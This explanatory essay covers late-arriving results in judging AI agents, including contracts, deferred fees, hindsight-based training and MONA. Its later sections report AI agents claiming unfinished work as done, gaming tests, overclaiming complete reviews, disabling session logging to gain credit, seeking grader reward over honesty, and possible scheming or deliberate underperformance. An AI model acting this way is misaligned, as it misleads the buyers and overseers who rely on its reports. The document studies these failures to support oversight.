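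An engineering manager may see three or four large redesigns in a career, and other changes obscure the result of each. Kahneman and Klein also warn that people who are skilled at one task become confident at another. Finance professionals, for example, get ample feedback on their short-term judgments, but feedback on their long-term ones is "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous". A manager who has checked hundreds of the agent's bug fixes may therefore feel qualified to judge its advice on splitting a program, but that confidence is poor evidence that the manager's judgment is accurate.

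Delay also causes a more specific mistake. Sterman (1987), in *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, studied the beer game, in which four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each orders beer from the next, and deliveries take weeks. Customers buy four cases a week at first and eight from week 5. This single change drove orders at the factory up to 32 cases a week on average before they collapsed. Teams' costs averaged ten times those of a simple ordering rule with well-chosen settings.

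The players kept ordering because they forgot what was already on its way. A player who fully counted the beer on its way would give it a weight of 1, and the average was 0.34. Afterwards, most players thought customer demand had risen and fallen, when it had been flat since week 5. Sterman could use only 11 of 48 games because of errors in the players' records. The discarded games tended to have slightly higher costs, so the typical team may have done worse than the teams in those 11 games.

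The payments company has a pipeline of 80 decisions. Suppose the first ten results are poor, and the head of engineering orders a second review of every new report. The next 70 results will come from decisions made before that review existed, so they may stay poor for almost two years even if the review works perfectly. Someone who forgets this will conclude that the second review failed and add a third.

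Practice helps, though it's unclear how much. Paich and Sterman (1992), in *Boom, bust, and failures to learn in experimental markets*, had 122 students manage a new product through five simulated ten-year periods. They improved on average, but practice didn't reduce the harm from strong, delayed feedback. Fu and Gonzalez found significant improvement with practice in the beer game. But that game fits about 36 weeks into 90 minutes, so players can see their mistakes and try again the same day, while the payments company would have to wait two years between attempts.

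Delay can also change which strategies people choose. In *Delays Impair Learning and Can Drive Convergence to Inefficient Strategies*, Rahmandad and Gary (2020) report two experiments with a simulated service firm. They found that longer delays pushed both ordinary participants and experienced managers towards options with quick returns, even when those were worse. Managers were also more confident in their initial beliefs, and did worse than other participants when those beliefs were wrong for the task.

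### Why prevention earns no credit

The whole company will thank an agent for repairing an outage in 40 minutes, but if the agent had prevented the outage, there would have been nothing to notice. Repenning and Sterman (2001), in *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems That Never Happened*, found this pattern in companies from car makers to financial firms. Most of the organisations they studied rewarded last-minute rescues over the work that makes rescues unnecessary, and promoted the rescuers, who then favoured people like themselves.

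In their explanation, output depends on hours worked and on the quality of the process. Skipping maintenance frees hours immediately, but the process deteriorates slowly, so output rises before it falls. Doing more maintenance lowers output at first and raises it later, and many managers give up during the early dip.

Managers can also misread the early gain. Suppose a manager demands six more hours of output a week. Staff find two by taking fewer breaks and four by secretly skipping training and maintenance. The manager attributes all six to harder work, three times its real effect, and concludes that staff had been slacking. When performance later declines, the manager applies more pressure. Repenning and Sterman based this account on over a dozen case studies and on simulations, which are better evidence of how the trap works than of how common it is.

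The same could happen with an AI agent. If the company renews its contract based on the number of features delivered in six months, an agent that skips tests and documentation will look better than one that writes them. The company would be slow to see the difference in outages. Suppose careful maintenance halves the chance that a part of the program fails in any quarter, from 10% to 5%. Detecting that difference reliably takes about 430 quarterly observations with careful maintenance and 430 without it. With 20 parts in each group, the company would need more than five years. Near misses, such as payments that succeed only on a second attempt, are more frequent, so the company could detect a difference in them sooner.

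### Starting small

While results are pending, the company can limit its possible losses through staged delegation. The agent first handles small decisions with quick results, and the company gives it larger ones as its record grows. The drawback is that the company forgoes good advice on large decisions while it waits. A clean record is also weaker evidence than people expect, since the true failure rate could still be almost 10% after 30 decisions without a serious failure. Ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 such decisions.

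The early stages also have to resemble the later ones. An agent that chooses office suppliers well may still be bad at designing software. If the company sends every new model back to the first stage, no model will reach the last. A reasonable compromise is to let a new model keep its predecessor's authority if it gives similar advice on the saved cases, and otherwise to move it back one stage.

The company can also begin with choices it can undo. Suppose the full split would gain €1 million or lose €1 million, with equal probability, so that its expected value is zero. Separating one minor service first costs €100,000, including the cost of merging it back if necessary, and predicts the full result correctly 70% of the time. If the company continues only after an encouraging trial, its expected gain is

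$$0.5\times(0.7-0.3)\times€1{,}000{,}000-€100{,}000=€100{,}000.$$

If the trial were right only 60% of the time, it would just break even. The trial also delays the benefits of a good split, and the company must decide before other businesses connect to the new service and make it hard to remove. Routinely preferring reversible choices can strengthen the preference for quick returns that Rahmandad and Gary found, so the company should reserve some capacity for slow projects.

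### Warranties and later audits

A warranty requires the vendor to repair specified faults or refund the customer. It suits faults that someone can trace to the work, such as two services recording different amounts for the same payment. Even a six-month warranty could cover many coding errors, since the extra bug fixes that AI-written code needed in open-source projects mostly came within weeks. But no warranty can sensibly cover the claim that the company should have kept a single program instead of separate services, because nobody will see how that alternative would have turned out.

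The vendor will charge for the risk. A 10% chance of a €500,000 fault adds at least €50,000 to a fair price. The company may also take less care once someone else pays for failures. If a fault occurs and there is a 20% chance that the vendor has gone out of business by then, its promise of €500,000 is worth only €400,000 on average. Withholding payment is safer because the company already has the money.

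An independent auditor could instead examine a random tenth of the agent's decisions after two years, including cases where the company rejected its advice. If each audit costs €20,000, four a year cost €80,000. Suppose the vendor can save €10,000 on a report by skipping checks, and an audit would detect this half the time. The penalty must then exceed

$$\frac{€10{,}000}{0.1\times0.5}=€200{,}000$$

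for cheating to be a bad bet. Few vendors would accept such a penalty for a cheap report.

The auditor usually won't be able to question the original model, which is another reason for the company to save the agent's logs with each report. Anthropic keeps the weights (the numbers that define a trained model) of models it retires, but normal requests to those models fail. It still offers Claude Opus 3 after retirement, but it hasn't promised to do this for every model.

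### What outcome-based contracts count

Some AI vendors already charge by results. Intercom sells Fin, an AI agent that answers customers' questions and handles sales enquiries, and charges for what it calls outcomes:

| How the conversation ends | Charge |
|---|---|
| The customer confirms that the answer helped | $0.99 |
| The customer leaves after an answer without asking for more help | $0.99 |
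| Fin identifies a sales prospect who meets the buyer's criteria | $9.99 |
| Fin asks a question and the customer never replies | None |
| The customer asks for a person | None |
| A technical error stops a procedure | None |

These terms protect buyers from paying for obvious failures, and both sides can check them easily. Intercom also charges only once per conversation, no matter how many questions Fin answers. However, handing a customer to a person counts as an outcome if it completes a set procedure.

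All of these events are visible when the conversation ends or soon afterwards. A customer who gives up in frustration and cancels a subscription the next month can still count as a success. Intercom clarified in a customer's forum thread, *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*, that a later reply from the buyer's own staff doesn't cancel the charge either. The terms also give the vendor a small incentive to make the agent answer when it should ask a question, because the vendor is paid if the customer goes silent after an answer but not after a question. This incentive is inferred from the prices, which aren't evidence that Fin behaves this way.

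A similar contract for the payments company might pay the vendor whenever a new service starts running separately. The vendor would be paid quickly, but the company would have no assurance that the separate services it bought save money.

### Holding back part of the fee

To pay for the late result itself, the company has to defer payment. Suppose a vendor wants €100,000 today and raising money costs it 15% a year. If it has to wait two years, it will want about €132,000. If it is also paid only when the project succeeds, it will want about €220,000 if it expects a 60% chance of success, and about €331,000 if it expects a 40% chance. An offer of €250,000 would therefore attract the more confident vendor and deter the other. Provided that vendors can judge their own chances, their responses tell the company something about how likely they are to succeed before work begins.

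At €220,000, the expected payment to the first vendor is €132,000, but the company keeps its money for two years. If it can earn 8% a year on it, the deferral costs only about €13,000 in today's terms. Disputes over the baseline and how much of the saving to credit to the vendor could easily cost more. The vendor would also have a reason to recommend whichever projects are most likely to trigger payment.

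Banking has detailed rules for deferred pay because a loan can look profitable for years before it fails. Since 16 October 2025, British banks must defer part of the bonuses of staff who take significant risks for at least four years, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2025). They must defer 40% of the first £660,000 and 60% of anything above it. For a £1 million bonus, that is

$$0.4\times£660{,}000+0.6\times£340{,}000=£468{,}000.$$

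The previous minimum was seven years for senior managers and five for other risk-takers. Regulators first proposed five and four years, as the Bank of England's *PS21/25* explains, but settled on four for everyone. The Bank of England's *PRA and FCA announce changes to banker bonuses for 2025* adds that the new rules encourage banks to link bonuses to failures of risk management as well as to success.

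Banks can also claw back bonuses they have already paid. The law firm Stephenson Harwood gives the period for this as five years, or seven for senior managers and people with large bonuses, and another firm, A&O Shearman, notes that it will become shorter for some staff. The payments company would find it simpler to withhold a fee for two years than to recover it from a vendor that has already spent it.

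Deferred pay can influence bankers because they know, when they approve a loan, that their own money depends on it. An AI model never receives the fee, and its developer may have withdrawn the model by the time the payment is due. The agent's instructions could mention the deferred fee, but the mention would have the same effect on the model if the fee didn't exist.

The fee can still influence the vendor's managers, who choose the model, decide how thoroughly to test it and can pay an engineer to check its reports. If the vendor builds its agent on another company's model, though, the fee may not influence that model's developer, which usually charges for use whatever happens to the payments company. The contract should therefore also cover what the vendor controls on the day of delivery. It could require the vendor to name the model behind each report, keep the logs for three years and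 repeat the tests on saved cases before switching to a new model.

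## Training AI on results that arrive late

Training can change how a model behaves, which a deferred fee cannot do. Many developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which raters compare a model's answers and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. Raters usually judge an answer as soon as they have read it. If its value depends on what happens later, they have to predict the consequences, so their rating is foresight feedback.

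The answer itself can influence that prediction. Suppose splitting the payments company's program would really save €0.2 million. A sober report leads the head of engineering to expect that amount, while an enthusiastic one leads them to expect €0.9 million and earns a better rating. Thousands of such ratings would train the agent to write enthusiastic reports.

### Rating an answer after seeing the consequences

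*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect and tested a remedy called hindsight simulation. A simulated user acts on the AI's advice, another model simulates the result, and the rater sees that result before giving a rating. The Association for Computational Linguistics published the final version of the paper in July 2026.

The difference lies in whose beliefs determine the expected value. If $U(s)$ is what the user can expect to gain when the true state of the world is $s$, then

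$$V_{\text{foresight}}=E_{s\sim b}[U(s)],\qquad V_{\text{hindsight}}=E_{s\sim P}[U(s)].$$

Here $b$ is what the rater believes after reading the answer, and $P$ is what a simulator estimates without reading it. The AI's wording can change $b$ but not $P$.

The researchers built three environments, in which a chatbot advised people on shopping, restaurants or online courses. In each, the user chose among three options, each with a price and eight features. The chatbot could see all the features, but the user had to ask about them. True utility was −1 if the chosen option didn't meet the user's requirement and 0 if the user chose nothing. Otherwise it was the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so someone who paid $1,000 when $800 would have been enough scored 0.8.

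A model with 70 billion parameters played the users and raters and simulated the consequences. These are the shopping results for a chatbot built on Llama-2-7B, with satisfaction on a scale from −1 to 1:

| How the chatbot was trained | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Ratings after simulated consequences | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| The same, with the chatbot's own model as the simulator | 0.49 | 0.12 |

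As training on immediate ratings went on, satisfaction rose but true utility fell. One chatbot told a customer that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. Training on immediate ratings also raised satisfaction and lowered utility in the restaurant and course environments.

Liang and colleagues then tested two shopping chatbots on 200 people. Right after the conversation, people rated them almost equally, at 3.74 out of 5 for the one trained on immediate ratings and 3.69 for the other. After buyers learned whether their purchase met the requirement, the average ratings were 2.65 and 3.71. True utility was −0.16 for the first chatbot and 0.43 for the second, so the first chatbot's users would have done better on average by buying nothing. Their regret rate, based on how many buyers returned the item, was 64%, compared with 23% for the second. The differences are very unlikely to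 be due to chance, but the study used only ten shopping scenarios.

### How much hindsight is enough

The paper's theorem concerns a rater who sees $N$ further steps of what happened. It assumes that the reward at each step lies between $\underline r$ and $\bar r$, and that each step counts $\gamma$ times as much as the one before, with $\gamma$ below 1. The rater is "Boltzmann-rational", which means that they make random mistakes but choose the better outcome more often as the difference grows. If both outcomes start from the same information, the probability that the rater prefers the first lies within

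$$\sigma\left(\beta\left(\Delta R\pm\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(\bar r-\underline r)}{1-\gamma}\right)\right),$$

where $\Delta R$ is the true difference in total reward, $\beta$ measures the rater's consistency and $\sigma$ converts the result into a probability. The error term shrinks as $N$ grows, so a rater who sees far enough ahead judges almost as well as one who sees everything.

How far ahead the rater needs to see depends on $\gamma$. Suppose the rater sees 24 monthly results. If each month counts 10% less than the one before ($\gamma = 0.9$), the unseen months can account for at most 8% of the largest possible difference. If each counts 1% less ($\gamma = 0.99$), they can account for up to 79%.

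The theorem limits the error from results the rater never sees, but not the error from results the simulator gets wrong.

### What the simulator doesn't know

Liang and colleagues argue that a simulator's mistakes do little harm because the chatbot's words cannot affect those mistakes, so the chatbot has no incentive to mislead anyone. The small drop in utility with the weaker simulator, from 0.18 to 0.12, supports this. But those simulators had product data that already showed whether a television had 8K resolution. Their task was easy compared with predicting the payments company's outages next year, which no data available at delivery can settle.

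By the data processing inequality, a future simulated from today's facts can't add information to them, though it can help a rater use the facts and ignore persuasive writing. If the simulator has no data on the hidden cost of reconciling payments, every rater will see a 4% saving instead of a 2% loss. Further training would only make the agent recommend such splits more reliably.

The simulator's errors also depend on which option the agent recommends, even if not on how it words the recommendation. Suppose ten designs are equally good and the simulator misjudges each one by a random amount, typically €0.5 million. The design it rates highest will look about €0.77 million better than it is. An agent trained on these ratings will tend to learn which designs the simulator overrates.

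The agent's influence is also hard to keep out of the simulation completely. The simulator shouldn't read the agent's report, but it needs a description of the plan, so someone other than the agent should write a neutral one. Liang and colleagues accept that processes with many stages will need more elaborate simulations than theirs.

### Training on cases that have already ended

Developers can use old cases instead of invented futures. They give the model only what people knew at the time, ask for a judgment, and reward it if the judgment matches the known result. The consultancy's hundred finished software projects would be far too few for this. Science has millions of papers with public citation counts, so researchers can test the idea there.

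In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) made 720,341 pairs of papers, each pair from the same field and period. Their model read the titles and abstracts and had to identify which paper had more citations. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) used 11,488 pairs of methods. Their model read a research goal and two methods, then predicted which method had scored better on a particular benchmark.

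Both studies showed each pair in both orders and gave credit only if the answer was right both times. Random guessing therefore scores 25%, and always picking the first option scores zero.

| Test | Before training | After training | General model for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| More citations, main test (Tong and colleagues) | 69.7% | 82.7% | 81.6% (GPT-5.4) |
| More citations, papers from 2025 | 71.7% | 83.1% | None given |
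| Better benchmark score, main test (Mule and colleagues) | 20.1% | 77.1% | 61.1% (GPT-5) |
| Better benchmark score, newer results outside language processing | 3.6% | 45.7% | 46.0% (GPT-5) |

Training clearly helped, but the trained model's advantage over a strong general model is less certain. With 1,000 test pairs, the gap between 82.7% and 81.6% could easily be chance. On newer benchmarks from other fields, the trained model lost its lead over GPT-5, although a variant trained to reason first reached 49.1%. The two papers in each citation pair also had clearly different citation counts, so 82.7% doesn't measure how well the model would handle a close choice between two research directions.

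Tong and colleagues used their judge to train a second model to propose ideas. Three other language models rated its ideas above the untrained version's 81.5% of the time. Nobody carried out these ideas, and in the ideation–execution study, AI ideas that had impressed expert reviewers mostly disappointed once they were carried out.

### How old cases can teach the wrong lesson

A model tested on old cases may already know how they ended. Tong and colleagues checked for this by testing their judges on papers published after the release of the models the judges were built from, and the improvement remained. They report no such check for GPT-5.4, which may have learned in training which of the older papers became famous.

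The main test by Mule and colleagues has a subtler leak because its training and test ideas come from the same years. The model therefore trained on some ideas newer than those it had to judge. On the easiest pairs, almost all the trained models tended to pick the newer idea. One variant's explanations included the phrase "more recent" as a reason for its choices, although the descriptions had no dates.

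In *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) scored AI-written research proposals by their similarity to the closest paper published later. Training raised the best model's score from 63.0 to 69.7. But the researchers took each research question from a later paper, after removing that paper's key ideas, whereas finding the question is often part of real research. Before training, the model scored 62.6 when given only the question, almost as high as the 63.0 it scored when also given earlier papers.

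This kind of score also rewards mainstream ideas. A proposal that nobody pursued gets a low score even if it would have worked. Citations have a similar bias. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) points out that they reflect a laboratory's visibility and prestige more than the quality of its research. Prestige probably doesn't explain all of the improvement that Tong and colleagues found, since the improvement remained when they compared papers linked to the same researcher. Their judge could still prefer fashionable approaches.

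Citations also accumulate slowly. The 2025 papers had less than two years to collect them, so the test measured early popularity. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that some influential papers attract few citations at first. Developers can wait years for better data or train on an early indicator that may be misleading.

Trehan and Chopra avoid the wait by asking models to choose between the next step a paper's authors recommended and a plausible alternative. Eight models chose the authors' step regardless of which option was shown first 45.0% to 67.5% of the time. Choosing the option whose text was more similar to the project description would have scored 80%. Agreement with the authors is also a weak measure of judgment, because nobody knows yet whether their choice was better.

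Records of business decisions would have the same bias as decision markets. If companies tend to split their programs in good years, a model trained on the records might wrongly attribute the year's good results to the split.

### Will slow feedback hold back AI judgment?

Some researchers expect the scarcity of data on long-term results to slow the training of AI on long tasks. A developer could start 100,000 two-year tasks at once, but the first rewards would arrive two years later. If each new round of tasks had to build on the results of the last, there would be only five rounds in a decade. A model that learns from software tests can go through many rounds in a day.

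Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Their evidence includes a test in which an AI system worked on the research questions behind two NeurIPS submissions, and the submissions' authors assessed the results. The system used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days and $3,000 of computing for each paper, according to Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026). It ran hundreds of experiments and reviewed the literature well, but the submissions' authors gave it overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. It settled on a hypothesis too early, didn't backtrack when a method failed, and reviewed its own work too leniently.

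Two projects are a small sample, and authors may be hard on work that competes with their own. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, used an objective measure and report a similar weakness. They asked agents to find a new training method that could match one from a recent paper the agents had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of that method's gains.

These results show that AI systems are weak at open-ended research, but they don't show that slow feedback is the cause. The agents in the second test could measure the gains from their own methods during the task. Newsroom America also reports that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments in METR's evaluations, and that task involves no wait for results. A shortage of training on choosing research directions could still explain part of the weakness.

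The opposing argument is that judgment learned on quick tasks will carry over to slow ones. Some evidence suggests that learned judgment transfers between subjects. When Tong and colleagues trained their larger model only on computer science papers, its accuracy also rose by 3 to 7 percentage points in mathematics, physics and other fields. The general model GPT-5.4 did almost as well as their specialised judge. But the benchmark forecasters lost most of their advantage on unfamiliar subjects, and none of these studies tested transfer from quick results to slow ones.

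METR's finding that the length of tasks AI can complete doubled every four months doesn't test this either, because METR measures length by how long the work takes a person, not how long the result takes to appear. A more direct test would be to train a model on papers' citations after one year and see whether it can predict their citations after ten.

Some people run companies or laboratories well for decades despite having seen the results of very few long-term decisions, which is another reason for optimism. If they learned from books, short projects and other people's mistakes, an AI might be able to do the same. However, it is hard to tell skill from luck in such careers. If 1,000 managers each decided four redesigns by tossing a coin, and each choice had an even chance of being right, about 62 would get all four right. Kahneman and Klein's work also gives little reason to trust a manager's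 intuition when feedback is rare.

On this evidence, slow feedback seems more likely to delay good AI judgment than to prevent it, because some of what models learn elsewhere transfers. It is much less clear how long the delay will be.

### Approving each step

Developers can avoid waiting for a late result by rewarding each step when the agent takes it. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward for a step includes everything that follows from it. *MONA*, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", uses only

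$$r_t=r_t^I+r_t^A,$$

where $r_t^I$ is the immediate reward and $r_t^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how much the step improved future prospects. As *MONA* (2025) explains, the overseer can look far ahead, but training gives the agent no reward for later results.

Suppose the payments company's agent proposes separating two shared database tables first. An engineer rates how useful that step would be for the whole project, and the agent gets its reward the same afternoon. If the agent proposed a step whose purpose the engineer couldn't understand, it would get no extra reward, even if the step proved useful two years later. This discourages multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent follows a plan of several steps to get reward without doing the intended work.

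It also discourages good plans whose value the overseer can't see. For example, a €20,000 tool for comparing payment records might save €300,000 in the second year, but the engineer sees only its cost. Training on the engineer's approval would then teach the agent not to build the tool, although training on final results could eventually teach it to. The engineer's rating is also still foresight feedback, so a persuasive explanation can win approval for a bad step. *MONA* accepts this tradeoff on the grounds that reward hacking within a single step is easier to address.

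The late results can then improve the overseer. After two years, the company can compare the engineer's ratings with the actual savings. If the highly rated steps saved no more than the others, the company should change how it rates steps before using ratings to train another agent.

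## What late results mean when the AI may be misaligned

After two years, the payments company may find that its engineer approved the wrong steps, but it will have relied on the agent the whole time. The delay could do more harm if the agent is misaligned, meaning that it doesn't reliably pursue what its developer and buyer intend. The argument has four steps:

1. An AI agent can be very useful on work whose results appear soon.
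2. The same agent can fail on work whose results appear late.
3. Buyers decide how much to delegate from the results they have seen.
4. Their dependence on the agent therefore grows before the late results arrive.

If all four are true, companies could come to depend on a misaligned AI even if each company acted sensibly on the evidence it had and the AI did not plan this.

There is strong evidence that agents are useful where results come quickly. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote Redwood Research's post on misalignment, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that AI is especially good at AI research and development, partly because developers can verify much of that work and improve it against metrics. There is only partial evidence that failures are concentrated in work with late results. Studies from 2026 show agents misreporting work that is hard to check, but the researchers examined the work when it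 was delivered and didn't wait to see its consequences.

No study described here has measured whether buyers of AI services neglect late results, although managers in Rahmandad and Gary's experiments favoured quick returns when delays were long. The growth in dependence is a matter of arithmetic, provided that delegation keeps increasing. Suppose the total number of decisions a company has delegated doubles every $D$ months, and each decision takes $L$ months to show its result. The share of those decisions with known results is then

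$$2^{-L/D}.$$

With a doubling every six months and a two-year wait, the company knows the results of one decision in 16, or about 6%.

A long run of visible successes wouldn't show whether the agent is aligned either. Suppose there is a 20% chance that it works properly only where somebody will check. Such an agent succeeds on checked work as often as a well-aligned one, so after a thousand visible successes the chance is still 20%.

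### Three explanations for one bad report

Suppose the agent's 40-page report leaves out the cost of reconciling payments between the new services, and that cost later turns the expected saving into a loss. The head of engineering would have received the same report under any of three explanations. The agent may have made an ordinary error. It may have skipped a difficult estimate because its training rewarded reports that looked complete. Or it may have known about the cost and left it out to serve some aim of its own, which would be deliberate underperformance.

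The explanations differ in what the company should expect if it investigates, and in what might help:

| Explanation | If someone asks whether anything is missing | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary error | The agent has no omission to report | Better data or a more capable model |
| Training that favours apparent success | The agent often admits the gap | Training that rewards admitting gaps |
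| Deliberate underperformance | The agent may deny the gap | Methods for detecting hidden aims |

Redwood Research found that agents that had falsely claimed to finish a task usually admitted it when asked directly. Greenblatt attributes most of these false claims to habits learned in training and doubts that they reflect intentional sabotage. Asking directly takes little effort and is worth doing, but a reassuring answer cannot rule out deliberate underperformance.

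Researchers can sometimes separate the explanations by experiment. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) from Apollo Research and OpenAI studied whether models seek high scores from their grader, the automatic process that scores their answers. When the grader rewards good work, a model that seeks high scores behaves exactly like one that tries to do good work. The researchers therefore trained two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy's documents implied that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty, and the other's implied the reverse. They then gave both copies a coding task that could be finished only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

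The experiment used versions of OpenAI's o3 model from early and late in its training. The early version broke the promise 40% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 24% if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For the late version, the figures were 87% and 9%. These versions had received no safety training, and o3 is now an old model, so the figures don't describe any current product. They are good evidence that training can make a model's behavior depend more on what it has learned about what its grader rewards.

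An agent's motives may also change after its release. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* warns that AIs that pursue whatever helped them do well in training could develop longer-term aims during deployment, for instance through text that many copies share. If that happened, good results from the company's first decisions would be weaker evidence about its agent today, even if the vendor had never replaced the model.

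### How agents report work that is hard to check

Redwood Research's April 2026 post draws mostly on Greenblatt's use of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. In one case, an agent ran a script to set up new computers, saw errors showing that the script had failed, and told Greenblatt only that the job was done. In another, an agent had to change how a program handles simultaneous tasks. It wrote the new functions but left the program using the old ones, so the existing tests still passed, and in its summary it described this as keeping the old versions for compatibility.

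Greenblatt saw AI agents cheat well over half the time on some very hard tasks with no clean automatic score. Having a second AI review the work helped, but persuasive write-ups partly misled the reviewers too. This is one person's experience of unusually demanding work. Greenblatt gives a 70% chance that cheating will be much rarer on similar work within a year, but thinks it very likely to persist on tasks where experts disagree and no program can check the answer.

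Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, measured the problem in newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. They gave twelve models five review tasks, such as deciding whether a payments service was ready for release. They planted defects in some of the files, which were short enough for a model to read all of them together. They counted a file as opened if the agent saw even one line that appeared nowhere else, then compared the logs with each agent's claims.

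| What the agent did | Share of 1,140 runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Opened every file | 32% | 32% |
| Skipped files and said so | 13% | 77% |
| Skipped files without mentioning it | 19% | 42% |
| Skipped files but claimed a complete review | 36% | 58% |

Four-fifths of the incomplete reviews were therefore misleading. The agents that admitted skipping files missed the most defects, but they warned the buyer to look again. These differences are partly due to the tasks, since agents admitted gaps more often when checking mathematical proofs, where defects were harder to find. Smyth and colleagues adjusted the tasks until they reliably produced the behaviour, so these rates shouldn't be taken as typical of everyday work.

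More capable models in the same family were no more honest about incomplete reviews. Requiring agents to delegate some of the work to other agents led them to open more files, but at least 83% of the reviews that remained incomplete were still misleading. After o3 made false claims about its own actions, OpenAI trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out after that change, and 94% of their incomplete reviews were still misleading.

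Smyth and colleagues suggest two ways training could cause this, though they tested neither. Graders may be unable to tell finished work from a convincing description of it, and may even give a lower score to an honest admission that the work is unfinished. Or the training tasks may have been so easy that models always did what they claimed, so training never separated doing the work from saying it was done.

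A log exposes these false claims quickly, so the payments company can run the same check on its own agent. It should keep the log where the agent can't reach it. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) describes an agent that shut down the program recording its session and still got credit for solving the task. In the same paper, agents faked success most often in open-ended, science-style tasks with no automatic check.

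Developers report similar conduct in their system cards, the documents they publish about new models. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic acknowledges in its card for Claude Opus 5 that the model can pass on other agents' claims without verifying them, and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists overclaiming success among the misaligned behaviours in coding work. Bowkis and colleagues cite two other cards for results on deliberately extreme coding tasks, which no honest attempt could complete. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 lied about having finished in 29% of samples.

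Anthropic called Claude Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far on nearly every measure. But Redwood Research argues that agents misbehave most on tasks near the limit of their ability, and that this limit moves with each model, so scores on a fixed set of tests can improve while behavior on the hardest current work does not.

### Using AI research to show that AI is safe

The argument is most serious for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend. Bowkis and colleagues examine a plan in which AI agents gather evidence that the next model isn't scheming (pursuing a hidden objective). If the evidence looks good enough, developers deploy that model, which then helps to assess its successor. They argue that the plan could go badly wrong even if no agent sabotages anything.

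Researchers can't safely give a model the chance to cause a disaster and see what it does, so they use substitutes such as honesty tests. They must then judge how much these tests reveal about how the model would behave when the stakes are real. They also have to combine findings that may share a flaw. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of scheming before anyone studies it, and ten papers each report a result that is twice as likely if it isn't scheming. If the papers are independent, the chance of scheming falls to about 0.02%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that all ten rest on a mistaken theory and would have reported the same results either way. The chance of scheming is then about 2.5%, a hundred times higher, and ninety more papers based on that theory would barely reduce it.

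AI could make such flaws more common and harder to find. Agents built from the same model share many errors, and training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice while leaving those they miss. Agents may also make mistakes that reviewers wouldn't think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent naming a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. In most fields, people correct errors after later events reveal them, but in this field that event could be the deployment of a misaligned AI.

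In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith is more optimistic because researchers can check much of alignment research with experiments or mathematics. They can inspect and change a model's internal workings and see the effect at computer speed, while biologists and physicists often have to wait for physical processes. Carlsmith would use AI for this checkable research first, then use it to study how people can judge the conceptual work that experiments can't settle. For example, researchers could withhold recent string theory results from a model and see whether physicists from other fields can reproduce them with its help. They could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and test which kinds of AI assistance help people find them.

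Chen, Wen and Kirchner provide evidence for Carlsmith's view in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. Agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 designed training methods to reduce ten faults in small models, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong). For every fault, the agents' best method also improved the model's score on a test the agents had never seen. Human researchers proposed methods for seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human one each time. But the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' best method was the top of roughly 150 attempts.

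Chen and colleagues found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 attempts. Most of it was rerunning the same method in the hope of a lucky score, and no cheating attempt became a reported result. The figure counts only cases that an automatic monitor flagged and Claude Opus 4.8 confirmed, so the true rate could be higher.

Their results also contain a small example of a diffuse harm. The check on side effects could miss drops of about 11 points in other abilities. Instruction-following scores fell under all ten reported methods, but each drop was small enough to pass the check. That consistency suggests a real decline, even if some of the comparisons share a starting score.

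This supports Carlsmith on faults that people already know how to measure. Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise. Even when an experiment succeeds, people still have to judge how much it shows about a new and more capable model, and that judgement worries Bowkis and colleagues. Carlsmith agrees that a safety case, the full argument that a model is safe, is partly conceptual, and that a developer may not get a second try if it is wrong. The main disagreement is over how much experiments can achieve. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that they can lead to AIs as good as the best human alignment researchers, without needing major conceptual advances that nobody could test.

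Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* considers when people could let AIs do nearly all of this research and make the strategic decisions as well. Its conditions include the following:

- The AIs aren't scheming, and nothing else makes tests of their behaviour badly misleading, such as the AIs acting differently because they know they are in a test.
- They try to do good work even when nobody can check it.
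- Their judgement is about as good as that of leading human experts, including on questions with little or no feedback.
- They remain this way through the equivalent of years of work, and people can still correct them or shut them down.

Redwood hopes that AIs that are good enough, even if imperfect, would make their successors better aligned and wiser, but it is unsure how hard it would be to reach that point. To test the conditions, it suggests weakening human oversight during training, measuring how much worse the AIs behave on tasks that people can still check, and extrapolating to tasks that people can't.

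Redwood also proposes long trial projects. An AI working at 50 times human speed could do two years of a person's work in about two weeks, so these trials are more practical than they sound. But speed doesn't shorten the wait for events in the outside world, such as the payments company's outages.

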